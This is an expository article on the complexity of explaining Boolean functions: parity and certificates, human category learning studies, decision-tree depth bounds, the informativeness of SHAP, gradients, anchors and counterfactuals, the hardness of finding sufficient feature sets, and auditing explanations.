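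If the radius is at most δ/L, the local bound is easy to justify, because the output can't change by more than δ inside the ball and the constant f(x) is a good enough explanation. For larger balls, Rao cuts the ball into small ones and uses a program that returns the right constant for each. But the program must store those constants or compute them from f, and the bound doesn't count the bits this takes, so the proof works only for small balls.

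Small balls don't help with parity, because each one contains only a single Boolean input. One flip moves the input a distance of 1 and changes the output by 1, so L is at least 1. For any error δ below 1, a ball of radius δ/L around x therefore contains no other Boolean input. Treating d as fixed also leaves out the main difficulty, that the number of features can grow. The global bound is only an upper limit for smooth functions in general. With L/δ = 4 and 20 features, (L/δ)^d is about a trillion, but the program for parity takes a few lines.

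Rao's measure also doesn't count the bits needed to specify where a local explanation applies. For example, "the output is 1 here and 0 after any single flip" sounds short, but it takes 20 bits to specify which of the 2^20 inputs "here" refers to, and the global rule doesn't need those bits.

### What people find hard

In Rao's account, the constant is negligible for very complex functions, but it matters a great deal for small ones. With three features, making XOR a basic operation can change parity from the most complex function to one of the simplest. This is a reason to ask which operations people find basic.

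In 1961, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins trained people to sort objects with three two-valued features, such as shape, size and colour, into two categories of four objects each. If we ignore which feature is which and how its values are labelled, there are six ways to split the objects, known as Types I to VI. Type I was the easiest to learn, followed by Type II, then Types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard. Type VI, which is three-bit parity, was the hardest.

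Feldman proposed in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000) that a category is hard to learn if its shortest formula in AND, OR and NOT is long. A formula's length is the total number of times features appear in it. The table compares Feldman's lengths with two others that we can work out by hand.

| Type | Function | Feldman's length | Shortened further | With XOR allowed |
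|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | one feature | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| II | XOR of two features | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| III | multiplexer with one address bit | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| IV | majority | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| V | XOR of one feature with the AND of the others | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| VI | parity | 10 | 10 | 3 |

(Some functions in the table appear with certain features or the output negated, which doesn't affect the length.)

Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. Feldman also ran experiments on 41 kinds of category with three or four features. For the original six, 27 people looked for 20 seconds at drawings of "amoebas" sorted into examples and non-examples, then classified each drawing from memory. Formula length is clearly relevant, but even combined with whether the examples were the smaller or the larger group, it explained only about half of the variation in accuracy across all 41 kinds.

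Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, objects that some of Feldman's formulas aren't the shortest possible, and that the correct lengths no longer predict the order. We can check this for Type III. If a, b and c are the features, four appearances are enough:

(NOT a AND NOT c) OR (NOT b AND c).

Type III is then as short as Type II, although people find Type II easier. *Pigeon category learning* (2019), which tested pigeons on the same tasks, describes people's performance on Type II as exceptionally strong and notes that researchers have come to treat it as the hallmark of using rules.

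*Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) proposes replacing formula length with invariance, which measures how much of a category stays the same when a feature is flipped. In Type II, flipping the irrelevant feature never moves an object out of the category. In Type III, flipping any of the three features moves half of the objects out. In Type VI, which is parity, every flip moves every object out, so parity is the hardest type on this measure too. The same property gives parity its long certificates.

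People succeed with XOR on two features, but the last column of the table suggests that XOR is not one of their basic operations, at least for people without special practice. If XOR were as basic as AND, parity should be about as easy as Type V and easier than majority, but it was the hardest of all. Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, point out that researchers usually assume a set of basic operations instead of determining it from data, and compare different sets by how well each predicts people's learning curves.

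Practice may change which pieces people use. Tano, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a more flexible Language of Thought*, showed people 16 objects, each with four coloured lights that could be on or off, and measured how long they took to learn which objects belonged to a category. After a warm-up, 23 people learned the XOR of two lights, then the parity of three, then another XOR. The parity category has length 5 if the language includes XOR and 19 if it doesn't, counting both operators and features. A control group of 21 people learned categories built from AND and OR instead. Both groups then learned the same two new categories.

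| New category | After XOR training | After AND and OR training |
|---|---|---|
| One light on, and exactly one of two others on | 111 seconds | 214 seconds |
| One light on, and at least one of two others on | 143 seconds | 76 seconds |

Tano and colleagues conclude that people can quickly add XOR to the operations they use. The XOR group is unlikely to have simply been better at such tasks, since it took almost twice as long as the control group when the category used OR (second row). It is less clear that the training created a new basic operation. People may already have had XOR and learned to expect it, and the model that Tano and colleagues fit to the data represents learning as a rise in the probability of using XOR.

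Parity is also easier to describe with lights than with shapes and sizes. A person can simply count the lights that are on, but to count "ones" among large, round and red, they must first choose arbitrarily which value of each feature is a one. "An odd number of ones" is therefore a short explanation only for someone who already sees the features as things to count.

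## If every input has a short explanation, must the whole function be simple?

Parity has long certificates at every input, and a random function has them at almost every input. The multiplexer has short certificates everywhere, and this guarantees that it also has a small decision tree. If every input of a function has a certificate with at most k features, then a single decision tree that reads at most k² features of any input computes the whole function. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) credits this classical result to independent work by Blum and Impagliazzo, Hartmanis and Hemachandra, and Tardos.

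### From short certificates to a shallow tree

A 1-certificate is a certificate for the output 1, and a 0-certificate is a certificate for the output 0. The proof in Beame and Birnbaum's lecture notes, *Decision Trees, Certificate Complexity, and Håstad's Switching Lemma* (2008), starts from the fact that any 1-certificate and any 0-certificate give different values to at least one feature. Otherwise, some input would satisfy both certificates, and its output would have to be both 1 and 0.

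Now suppose we want to find f(x) for an unknown input x by asking for one feature at a time. Buhrman and de Wolf describe a procedure of this kind:

1. Pick any 1-certificate that fits the answers so far. If there is none, the output is 0.
2. Ask for those of its features that we don't yet know.
3. If the answers match the certificate, the output is 1. If not, go back to step 1.

This procedure settles the output in at most k rounds. Take any input y that has output 0 and still fits all the answers, and let Z be a 0-certificate for y with at most k features. The 1-certificate we pick next must disagree with Z on some feature. We can't have asked for that feature already, because both certificates fit the earlier answers and would agree on it. We therefore ask for at least one new feature of Z in each round. If y still fits after k rounds, we know every feature in Z, and x satisfies Z, so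 the output is 0. If no such y is left, the output is 1. We ask at most k questions per round, so at most k² in total. The choice of certificate depends only on the answers so far, so the procedure is a decision tree.

The bound can be better than k² if one output is easier to certify than the other. Let C₀ be the largest certificate size needed at any input with output 0, C₁ the same for output 1, and D the depth of the shallowest tree that computes f. Then

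$$\max(C_0, C_1) \;\le\; D \;\le\; C_0 \cdot C_1.$$

The first inequality holds because the features checked along a path in the tree form a certificate for every input that follows that path. Having short certificates for every input is therefore equivalent, up to squaring, to having a shallow tree.

Short certificates guarantee a shallow decision tree only when both outputs have them. OR has 1-certificates of size 1, but its tree has depth n because the all-zeros input can be certified only by reading every bit. If an explanation method gives short reasons for every acceptance but none for the rejections, the function may have no shallow tree.

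*Boolean Function Complexity Measures* (Kopparty, Cai and Langley, 2020) compares the theorem to the statement "P = NP ∩ co-NP", which would mean that if a problem's yes and no answers both have short proofs that are quick to check, we can also find the answer quickly. The analogous statement is true for decision trees if we count only the features read, not the time spent searching for certificates.

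### An example with certificates of size 3

For k = 3, the theorem guarantees a decision tree that checks at most nine features on any input. One example is a function of nine features in three groups, a, b and c, that outputs 1 exactly when every group contains at least one 1. Kayal and colleagues call functions of this form Tribes. A 1-certificate consists of a single 1 from each group, and a 0-certificate consists of a group whose three features are all 0, so every input has a certificate of size 3.

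Suppose the unknown input has a = 010, b = 001 and c = 000. The procedure might run as follows.

| Round | 1-certificate picked | New answers | Unread part of the 0-certificate c1 = c2 = c3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 = b1 = c1 = 1 | a1 = 0, b1 = 0, c1 = 0 | c2, c3 |
| 2 | a2 = b2 = c2 = 1 | a2 = 1, b2 = 0, c2 = 0 | c3 |
| 3 | a2 = b3 = c3 = 1 | b3 = 1, c3 = 0 | none |

After eight questions, no 1-certificate fits the answers, so the output is 0. But any order of questions needs all nine for some input. If the last feature read in each group is 1 and the rest are 0, the output stays undetermined until the last question. Buhrman and de Wolf use the same construction with k groups of k features to show that the bound of k² can't be improved in general.

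The tree is still much smaller than a tree for parity. If it checks the groups one by one and moves on from each group at the first 1, it has 40 leaves, while a tree for parity on nine bits needs 512.

### How many features can matter

A tree of depth k² contains at most 2^(k²) − 1 questions, so f can depend on at most that many features. This bound doesn't depend on n. If every output of a model with a million features has a certificate of size 3, the model uses at most 511 of those features.

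A direct argument gives a much smaller number. Suppose flipping feature i changes the output at x, and let x′ be the flipped input. Each of the two inputs has a certificate of at most k features. Both certificates must include i, so together they contain at most 2k − 2 other features, and x and x′ agree on all of them. Any input that matches x on those other features has output f(x) or f(x′), depending only on its value of feature i. Flipping i therefore changes the output on at least 1/4^(k−1) of all inputs.

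For k = 3, if a feature matters at all, flipping it changes the output on at least 1/16 of the inputs. At any one input, at most three features can change the output when flipped, because a certificate must include every such feature. The function can therefore depend on at most 3 × 16 = 48 features. *Relationships between the number of inputs and other complexity measures of Boolean functions* (Wellens, 2020) improves the general bound to ½·4^k, which is 32 for k = 3.

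So a function with short certificates everywhere is simple compared with a typical function on n features, but it may still be too complex for a person to understand. With k = 10, up to 524,288 features could matter by Wellens's bound, and a tree of depth 100 could have far too many leaves to write down. The function may also have no short description. Every function of ten features has certificates of size at most 10, but a random one takes about 1,000 bits to describe.

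In their 2021 paper on error-tolerant certificates, Blanc and colleagues use the gap between a tree's depth and its size. Their algorithm explains an input by following one path through a tree that approximates f, without constructing the rest. The tree may be too large to write out, but the explanations of different inputs are consistent because they all come from the same tree. A user can also compare two inputs by seeing how far down the tree they share a path.

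### When only some inputs have short certificates

The theorem needs a short certificate at every input. Consider the function

x1 AND parity(x2, …, xn).

If x1 = 0, the output is 0 whatever the other features are, so half of all inputs have a certificate of size 1. If x1 = 1, the function is parity on the other n − 1 features. A certificate for an input with output 1 then needs all n features. A certificate for an input with output 0 needs all the other n − 1 features but not x1, because an even number of ones among them makes the output 0 whatever x1 is.

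Someone who sampled a few explanations of this function could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is simple, since half of its explanations are as short as possible. But with 20 features, an exact tree needs 524,289 leaves. By the pairing argument, no tree with at most 19 questions per path is right on more than 75% of inputs, which is the accuracy of always answering 0.

We can make the exceptions rarer by requiring more features to be 1. With 100 features, let f be the AND of the first seven and the parity of the other 93. More than 99% of inputs now have a certificate of size 1, and the average size is about 1.7. An exact tree still needs more than 2^93 leaves, but always answering 0 is now right on 99.6% of inputs.

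This is an instance of a theorem of Smyth, on which Blanc and colleagues base their 2021 algorithm. If the average certificate is short, some shallow tree gives the right output on most inputs. The fewer errors we allow, the deeper the tree may have to be. So a function with short certificates on average can still be complicated, but only on a small share of the inputs. The theorem doesn't guarantee a shallow tree for the first example because its average certificate is long, with 10.25 of the 20 features.

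A more recent result also tolerates exceptions. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain a proof that David Turturean found with the help of an AI research system. The conjecture concerns how well ordinary algorithms can imitate quantum ones, but a central step is about certificates. Let the influence of a feature be the share of inputs on which flipping it changes the output. Then for any function that isn't constant,

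$$\max_i \text{Inf}_i(f) \;\ge\; 4\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[f(x)=1]}{C(f,x)}\right]\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}[f(x)=0]}{C(f,x)}\right].$$

If the two outputs are equally common and every input has a certificate of size at most 3, some feature has influence at least 1/9, no matter how many features there are. A few inputs with long certificates barely change this, because they remove only their own small terms from the averages. Even so, knowing only the value of a high-influence feature may not help us predict the output. This happens in parity, where every feature has influence 1.

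### What a reader learns from an explanation

Certificate size is only one way to judge an explanation. Günther and colleagues, whose informal conjecture links useful explanations to simple functions, ask instead what a reader can conclude from one. The answer depends on what the reader already knew, which they represent as a class F of functions that the model might be. The latest version of their paper, from November 2026, compares two subsets of this class:

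- F_predict contains the functions in F with the same output as f at the input x.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict for which the same explanation at x is also valid.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, making F_explain smaller than F_predict. But the functions it rules out may behave just like others that remain. Suppose the reader knows the model is a decision tree of depth 3 on continuous features, and the explanation is the gradient. The gradient is almost always zero, because a tree's output is constant within each leaf. The explanation rules out trees with a split exactly at x, but moving such a split by a tiny amount gives a tree that is still possible and has the same outputs on any data the reader is likely to have.

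Günther and colleagues therefore look at a random sample S of inputs and at the patterns of outputs that each set of functions can produce on it. An explanation is informative if, for some sample size,

$$\Pr_S\bigl(F_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0,$$

meaning that the explanation has a positive probability of ruling out some pattern that the output at x left possible. This is a weak requirement, since it is enough to learn something about a tiny region around x. Their main theorems show that common explanations often fail to meet it.

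| Explanation | Uninformative if the model may be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, or any polynomial | a function whose gradient is bounded and can't change too fast, or a polynomial of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
| SHAP values | a tree of any depth | a tree of at most a given depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | a tree of any depth | a tree of at most a given depth |
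| Anchor with precision 1 | | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual (some input with a different output) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of at most a given depth |
| Strong counterfactual (the nearest such input) | | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

A weak counterfactual is also informative for Lipschitz functions if the user sees the model's score at the counterfactual. A Lipschitz function's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance between two inputs.

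The negative results all rely on functions flexible enough to fit the explanation and the sample separately. If a function g has the right output at x, we can change it very close to x to give it the required gradient there, without changing its values at any finite set of sampled points. This works even if g must stay within a tiny distance of a straight line. So although the output and gradient at x fully determine a linear function, the gradient gives no information about the rest of a function that may be slightly wavy. The construction fails if there is a limit on how fast the gradient can change, because a change at x then affects a whole neighbourhood.

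SHAP values need not do better, even though they depend on inputs far from x, because a deep tree can fit each sampled point with a leaf so small that it hardly affects the averages used to compute them. The result holds even for additive models, where SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution exactly, if that contribution can be an arbitrarily deep tree. A feature's contribution at its current value then gives no information about its contribution at a slightly different one.

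Perfect anchors and strong counterfactuals are exceptions because they give information about a whole region of inputs. A perfect anchor guarantees the same output for every input in a box. The nearest counterfactual guarantees that no closer input has a different output. In practice, programs search for counterfactuals with heuristics that may not find the nearest one, so Günther and colleagues count practical counterfactuals as weak.

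Explaining more inputs doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that the anchors don't overlap. A model flexible enough to fit one explanation without changing its outputs on the sample can also fit many explanations this way.

### Certainty and probability

If an anchor has precision 0.95 for a model chosen beforehand, a user who predicts the anchor's output on a new random input that satisfies it will be right 95% of the time, however complex the model is. The result on imperfect anchors is consistent with this because it uses a tree designed around the sample. Once we draw a thousand random inputs that satisfy the anchor, some very deep tree gives all thousand the other output, using leaves that together take up less than 5% of the box. The anchor therefore rules out no pattern of outputs on the sample.

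Günther and colleagues study what a reader can rule out with certainty and leave a high-probability version to future work. Their negative results therefore matter less to someone who only needs to predict typical cases than to someone who wants to know how the model would treat one particular input, such as their own application after a change, since that input could be among the 5%.

### Boolean inputs and prior knowledge

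With n Boolean features, there are only 2^n inputs, so a large enough sample can contain all of them and leave no unsampled points where the function could change undetected. Any explanation that rules out even one function is then informative. Günther and colleagues prove a similar result for SHAP on functions that are constant on each cell of a finite grid.

Three-bit parity illustrates this definition. Outputs are ±1 and inputs are uniform. Suppose a user sees the output at one input and then gets either the certificate, which lists all three features, or the SHAP values, which for parity are the same for every feature. We can count how many functions remain possible in each case.

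| What the user already knows about f | After the output | After the output and certificate | After the output and SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 128 | 128 | 2 |
| it is the parity of some of the features, or the negation of one | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| it is the parity of all three, or its negation | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The certificate is trivial in every row because it guarantees the output only at x, which the user has already seen. If the user also knows that no shorter certificate exists, only 16 of the 128 functions remain, because flipping any one feature of x must then change the output. The SHAP values are much more informative. They let a user with no prior knowledge rule out every function except parity and a majority-like function, which repeats the output at x whenever at least two features keep their values.

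SHAP values almost identify parity, even though they describe the effect of its features very badly. The definition of informative counts everything an explanation implies, however hard the implication is to find. Here, a user could find the two that remain only by working out the SHAP values of all 128 functions.

The advantage also shrinks quickly as features are added. With 20 features, 2^1,048,575 functions are consistent with a single known output, but the SHAP values can take fewer than 2^1,000 combinations. Averaged over all functions, they therefore supply less than a thousandth of the missing information. "Informative" is a yes-or-no property, and Günther and colleagues propose measuring the amount of information as a next step.

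The second row works for any number of features. If a user knows that f is the parity of an unknown subset of the features, the nonzero SHAP values at one input show which features are in the subset. One local explanation is then enough to recover the whole function, although the user already knew most of it.

### Two senses of "simple"

The two results support the conjecture in different ways. By the certificate theorem, if every input has a short, exact explanation, then f has a shallow tree, whatever the reader knows. The theorems of Günther and colleagues concern a class of functions and apply even to one explanation at one input. A linear model is simple, but its gradient is uninformative to someone who thinks the model might be any differentiable function.

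For exact rules, the two approaches can give opposite answers. A single perfect anchor with nonzero coverage on continuous features is informative even if the model is an enormous tree, so one good explanation doesn't require a simple function. The function must be simple only if every input has a short certificate, as in the first theorem. Günther and colleagues recommend giving users extra information with an explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity or on how fast its output can change. A user can trust a certificate without this information, but can't tell from it whether other inputs have equally short certificates.

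### Earlier limits on attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved related results for attributions in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees only the attribution and must test which of two hypotheses about the model near x is true, such as whether its output rises or falls as one feature increases. The test's specificity is how reliably it accepts the first hypothesis when that hypothesis is true, and its sensitivity is how reliably it rejects the first when the second is true, each measured on the model where it is lowest. Ignoring the attribution and tossing a coin gives 1/2 for both.

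The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties. First, the attributions must sum to the difference between f(x) and the average output over a baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's attribution must depend only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. If the model could be any of a rich class, such as ReLU networks of reasonable size, no test based on these methods' attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

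This is because the attribution also depends on the model's outputs far from x, so we can choose how the model behaves near x and then adjust it elsewhere until the attribution takes any value we like. A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature raises the output, and a zero attribution doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

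The proof assumes continuous features, though Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values. It doesn't cover binary features, but the tiny SHAP values of 20-bit parity are misleading in a similar way.

Gradients do better in this setting because they correctly describe the effect of a small enough change to x. This is compatible with the finding that gradients are uninformative for differentiable functions, because the change may have to be smaller than the distance from x to any other input the user will ever see.

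### Explanations as suggestions

Günther and colleagues say that uninformative explanations can still help with exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm. For instance, if a developer of an X-ray classifier sees a large attribution on a watermark, they can remove the watermark from some images and run the model again. This tests directly whether the watermark affects the output, so the developer doesn't have to rely on the attribution as evidence.

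Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly to find out. For parity, a few queries can show that each feature's effect depends on the others. But a person affected by a decision usually can't query the model and has to rely on the explanation.

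## Which is harder to find and check, local explanations or global ones?

A local explanation covers a single output, and a global one covers the whole function. The smallest sufficient set of features is easier to find locally for linear models, but globally for decision trees and neural networks. A person who doesn't trust the provider of an explanation will also want to check it.

### One feature set for all inputs

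A global sufficient set is a set of features that forms a certificate at every input. In 2024, Bassan and colleagues proved that every function has exactly one such set from which no feature can be dropped. It consists of the features whose flip changes the output on at least one input. A global sufficient set must include all of these. They are also enough, because if two inputs agree on all of them, we can turn one into the other by flipping only features that never change the output.

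A simple search starts with all the features and drops each one in turn if the rest still suffice. Because the minimal global explanation is unique, the search finds it whatever order we use, but for local explanations the result can depend on the order. In the earlier example of x1 OR (x2 AND x3) at the input 111, trying to drop x1 first leaves {x2, x3}, while trying x2 first leaves {x1}.

For parity, the minimal global set contains all n features. The sets for AND and majority do too, so a user learns which features the function depends on but not how it combines them. The set is more helpful when parity depends on only a few of many features. For the XOR of two features out of 1,000, it contains just those two.

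### Linear models, decision trees and neural networks

Computer scientists compare the difficulty of such searches by sorting problems into complexity classes, based on how the work grows with the size of the problem. Here, that size includes the size of the model.

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. In coNP, every "no" answer has one.
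- Σ₂ᵖ contains problems of the form "is there a choice that works against every response?", where checking one choice against one response is quick.
- #P contains problems that ask for the number of solutions.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest problems in that class. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method solves the complete problems for NP or coNP, and that those for Σ₂ᵖ and #P are harder still. The table lists some results that Bassan and colleagues proved or collected, with the local version of each problem before the global one. Every entry other than P means that the problem is complete for that class.

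| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this set of features suffice? | P / coNP | P / P | coNP / coNP |
| Do some k features suffice? | P / coNP | NP / P | Σ₂ᵖ / coNP |
| Is this feature in every certificate? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP |
| What share of completions keep the output? | #P / #P | P / P | #P / #P |

Linear models are easy to explain locally because each feature's weight and value show how far it pushes the output and in which direction. We can rank the features by this push and add them to the explanation, strongest first, until the rest can't reverse the output.

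For global explanations, even deciding whether one feature ever affects the output can be hard. Suppose four features have weights 4, 7, 9 and 12, a fifth has weight 1/2, and the output is 1 if the weights of the features that are on add up to at least 20.25. The fifth feature matters only if some of the other weights add up to exactly 20, as 4, 7 and 9 do. If the cut-off is 18.25, it never matters, because no selection of the other weights adds up to 18. With hundreds of features and very large weights, finding such a selection is the subset-sum problem, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

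For trees and networks, the local search is hard because there can be so many candidate sets. An input can have exponentially many minimal certificates, and a program may have to compare many of them to find the smallest. In a network, even checking one candidate is hard. The global search doesn't require this comparison because there is only one minimal set, and a program can test each feature separately. For a tree, the method of Bassan and colleagues compares pairs of leaves. For a network, it takes about one call per feature to a verification program, which may be slow but is sometimes feasible.

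The third row shows a case where the local question is easier than the global one for networks. To learn whether a feature is in every certificate of x, we flip that feature and see whether the output changes. The global question is whether flipping it changes the output at every input. For parity, flipping any feature always changes the output.

These results concern the worst case, and parity is not a hard case. For 20-bit parity, we can run the model on x and on the 20 inputs that differ from it in one bit. Each flip changes the output, so these 21 runs prove that both the certificate and the global set must contain all 20 features. "Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the model. A decision tree for 20-bit parity has over a million leaves, so there are about 550 billion pairs of leaves to compare.

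### Allowing a few errors

In 2026, Bassan and colleagues studied the softer score described earlier, the probability that a random input and a second one that agrees with it on a set K of features get the same output. This is the precision of the rule that fixes the features in K, averaged over all inputs.

Averaging makes the score monotone, meaning that adding a feature never lowers it. If the features are independent, averaging also makes the score supermodular, meaning that the gain from adding a feature never shrinks as the set grows. The precision at a single input has neither of these useful properties. Bassan and colleagues use the function (x1 OR x2) AND x3 as an example. The table shows how much x1 adds to different sets when inputs are uniform.

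| x1 joins | Gain in precision at 111 | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| no features | 1/8 | 1/32 |
| x2 | 0 | 1/16 |
| x3 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| x2 and x3 | 0 | 1/8 |

As the set grows, the gains in the middle column rise and fall, while those in the right column never fall. Adding a condition to a rule can also lower its precision. For the input 100, whose output is 0, a rule with no conditions has precision 5/8, and fixing x1 = 1 lowers it to 1/2.

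The reason is visible in a formula from the proof. A set K divides the inputs into groups that agree on K, and a new feature splits each group in two. Let g₁ and g₀ be the shares of inputs with output 1 in the two halves. With fair coins, the gain in score is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(g_1-g_0)^2\bigr],$$

averaged over the groups. A square is never negative, so the score is monotone. If another feature is still unknown, g₁ − g₀ is an average over both of its values, and averaging can cancel differences but can't create them. So the gain is smaller, or at best the same, when fewer features are known. On parity the differences cancel completely until only one feature is still unknown.

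Because the score is monotone, we can again start with all the features and drop them one at a time, as long as the score stays above a chosen threshold. When we can't drop any single feature, we can't drop any group of features either, so the remaining set is minimal. For decision trees with independent features, this takes polynomial time, while the same task for a single input is NP-hard. But the minimal set may no longer be unique. For majority on 101 bits, all sets of the same size have the same score, so if 20 features are enough and 19 aren't, there are more than 10^20 minimal sets.

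For other models, Bassan and colleagues compute the score on a fixed data set instead of on all inputs. The search then takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, but the answer may describe the data more than the model. Suppose the data set has 10,000 random inputs with 1,000 binary features each. For any 30 features chosen in advance, there is about a 95% chance that no two inputs agree on all 30, in which case the score is a perfect 1 whatever the function is. If the function is the XOR of two features, the search could discard both.

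### Greedy search and hidden parities

Bassan and colleagues also analyse the opposite search, which starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. They bound how much larger the resulting set can be than the smallest possible one, but the bound involves dividing by the score gained from adding a first feature. For parity this gain is 0, so the bound gives no guarantee.

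Koriche and Bounia warn that this kind of greedy search misses interactions, and propose a method based on the Fourier expansion. They fix a maximum size k and look for the set K with the highest score, which with outputs of ±1 equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\Bigl(1+\sum_{S \subseteq K}\hat f(S)^2\Bigr).$$

The best set is therefore the one with the most squared Fourier weight. Majority on three bits has four terms, each with squared weight 1/4. A set of one feature contains one of these terms and scores 5/8, a set of two contains two and scores 3/4, and the full set contains all four and scores 1.

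Their algorithm finds the large terms by querying the function. It splits the terms into groups by whether they include the first feature, then splits those groups by the second, and so on. At each stage, it estimates the total squared weight of each group and drops groups with little weight. The squared weights add up to 1, so only a few groups can remain at each stage. The algorithm then discards features with little influence and tries every set of up to k of the rest. With high probability, the result's score is within a chosen ε of the best possible. For a fixed k and ε, the running time is polynomial in the number of features.

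On hidden parities of two or more features, the greedy search found the best set in 7 of 120 runs, while the spectral method found it in all 130 of its runs, some of which used other settings. No incomplete subset of the parity's features raises the true score, so the greedy search's successes must have come from sampling noise.

Koriche and Bounia also built a "Synergy Trap", which returns 1 if one particular feature is 1 and otherwise returns the parity of some other features. Apart from some negations, this is the function x1 AND parity(x2, …, xn) from the previous section, with irrelevant features added. The first feature alone raises the score from 5/8 to 3/4. Adding only some of the parity features then changes nothing, while adding all of them raises the score to 1. With k of at least 3, the greedy search stopped at 3/4 in 28 of 30 runs, and the spectral method found the full set every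 time.

So the warning is correct for hidden parities. But for parity on all n features, both methods are equally good for any k below n, because every set of k features scores 1/2.

The spectral method also needs many queries. By Koriche and Bounia's formula, a run with 16 binary features and k = 3 makes about 1.6 billion queries, although the function has only 65,536 inputs. With the other settings unchanged, the method uses fewer queries than a full truth table only when there are about 32 features or more. Raising k by one roughly quadruples the number of queries. A user who already suspects a hidden parity can find it with far fewer queries by flipping each feature once at a single input, which takes 17 queries for 16 features.

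Greedy search did much better on real data. Koriche and Bounia trained neural networks on nine data sets with 8 to 20 features. Greedy search found the best set in 211 of 270 runs, compared with 246 for the spectral method, but the greedy score was never more than 0.018 below the best. Greedy search took less than a second, while the spectral method took 4 to 41 minutes for k = 5 on the five data sets with reported times. Greedy search had particular trouble with tic-tac-toe, where winning depends on combinations of squares.

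### How many queries a certificate takes

The complexity results above assume that we can inspect the model. If we can only run it on inputs of our choice, we measure difficulty by the number of these queries. In their 2022 paper on certification, Blanc and colleagues assume that every input has a certificate of size at most k and ask how many queries it takes to find one for a given input x.

If the function is monotone (turning a feature on never changes the output from 1 to 0), a classic algorithm by Angluin needs about n queries. It starts with a large certificate and removes unnecessary features. An algorithm by Blanc and colleagues instead builds a certificate up from influential features, using on the order of k⁸ log n queries. Its dependence on n is close to the best possible, since any method needs on the order of k log n queries. But k⁸ is over 25 billion for k = 20, so the new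 algorithm is better only if certificates are very short and n is very large.

Without monotonicity, the number of queries must grow exponentially with k. The proof uses a function f that is 1 only if k randomly chosen features all have their required values, which are also chosen at random. If x is the all-ones input, f(x) is almost certainly 0, and any chosen feature whose required value is 0 certifies this by itself. But each query has only a 2^(−k) chance of making f equal 1, and until one does, the answers reveal almost nothing about which features matter. For k = 20 and a million features, even a 50% chance of finding a certificate of size 20 takes more than 500,000 queries.

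Blanc and colleagues also give a method for arbitrary functions that uses only random inputs. It goes through all sets of k features and rules out a set if some sampled input matches x on those features but has a different output. They state that about 2^k · k log n samples are enough, but their proof leaves out the 2^(−k) probability that a sample matches x on a given set. Including it raises the number to about 4^k · k log n.

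Certificates are also easier to check if we assume that every input has one with at most k features. If a set of features proposed as a certificate for x is not one, both outputs occur among the inputs that agree with x on that set, and each output accounts for at least 2^(−k) of those inputs. For k = 3, this is at least one in eight, so querying 35 of those inputs at random exposes a false certificate with 99% probability. Without the assumption, just one input among billions could have a different output from x.

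### Checking someone else's explanations

A company that screens job applicants controls both its model and the explanations it gives, so its explanations could make the model look fairer than it is. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg ask whether a regulator or a group of applicants could detect this by pooling what they receive. Their auditor sees a random sample of inputs, with the model's output and an explanation for each. Each explanation consists of a region and a simple function on it. The auditor can't choose the inputs and must estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that their local loss exceeds some threshold.

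The amount of data needed depends mainly on λ, the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. If ε is the error the auditor will accept and c₀ and c₁ are constants, then for some model and some explanations the auditor fails at least a third of the time with a sample of size

$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}.$$

For small ε, the data needed therefore grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. This holds even if every explanation is as simple as an anchor, with a box as its region and a constant as its function. One method that matches this rate splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one half on the inputs in the other half that fall in their regions. With uniform Boolean inputs, a rule with k conditions has λ = 2^(−k), so the auditor needs 100 · 2^k inputs to expect 100 in a given region.

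| Conditions in the rule | Share of inputs covered | Sample needed for about 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 800 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 100,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 100 million |
| 30 | about 1 in a billion | about 100 billion |

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg argue that the regions local explanations cover are usually tiny when there are many features. In their example, the inputs lie on three concentric spheres, and the middle sphere has a different output from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation on a ball is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the inputs, where d is the number of dimensions. With d = 20, 3^(1−d) is less than one in a billion.

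For parity, a region with constant output and no errors contains only one input. The lower bound doesn't formally apply, because it requires every point to have some feature whose exact value has probability zero, as with a person's weight. Boolean features don't meet this condition. The audit is trivial, because an honest explanation claims only an output that the auditor has already seen.

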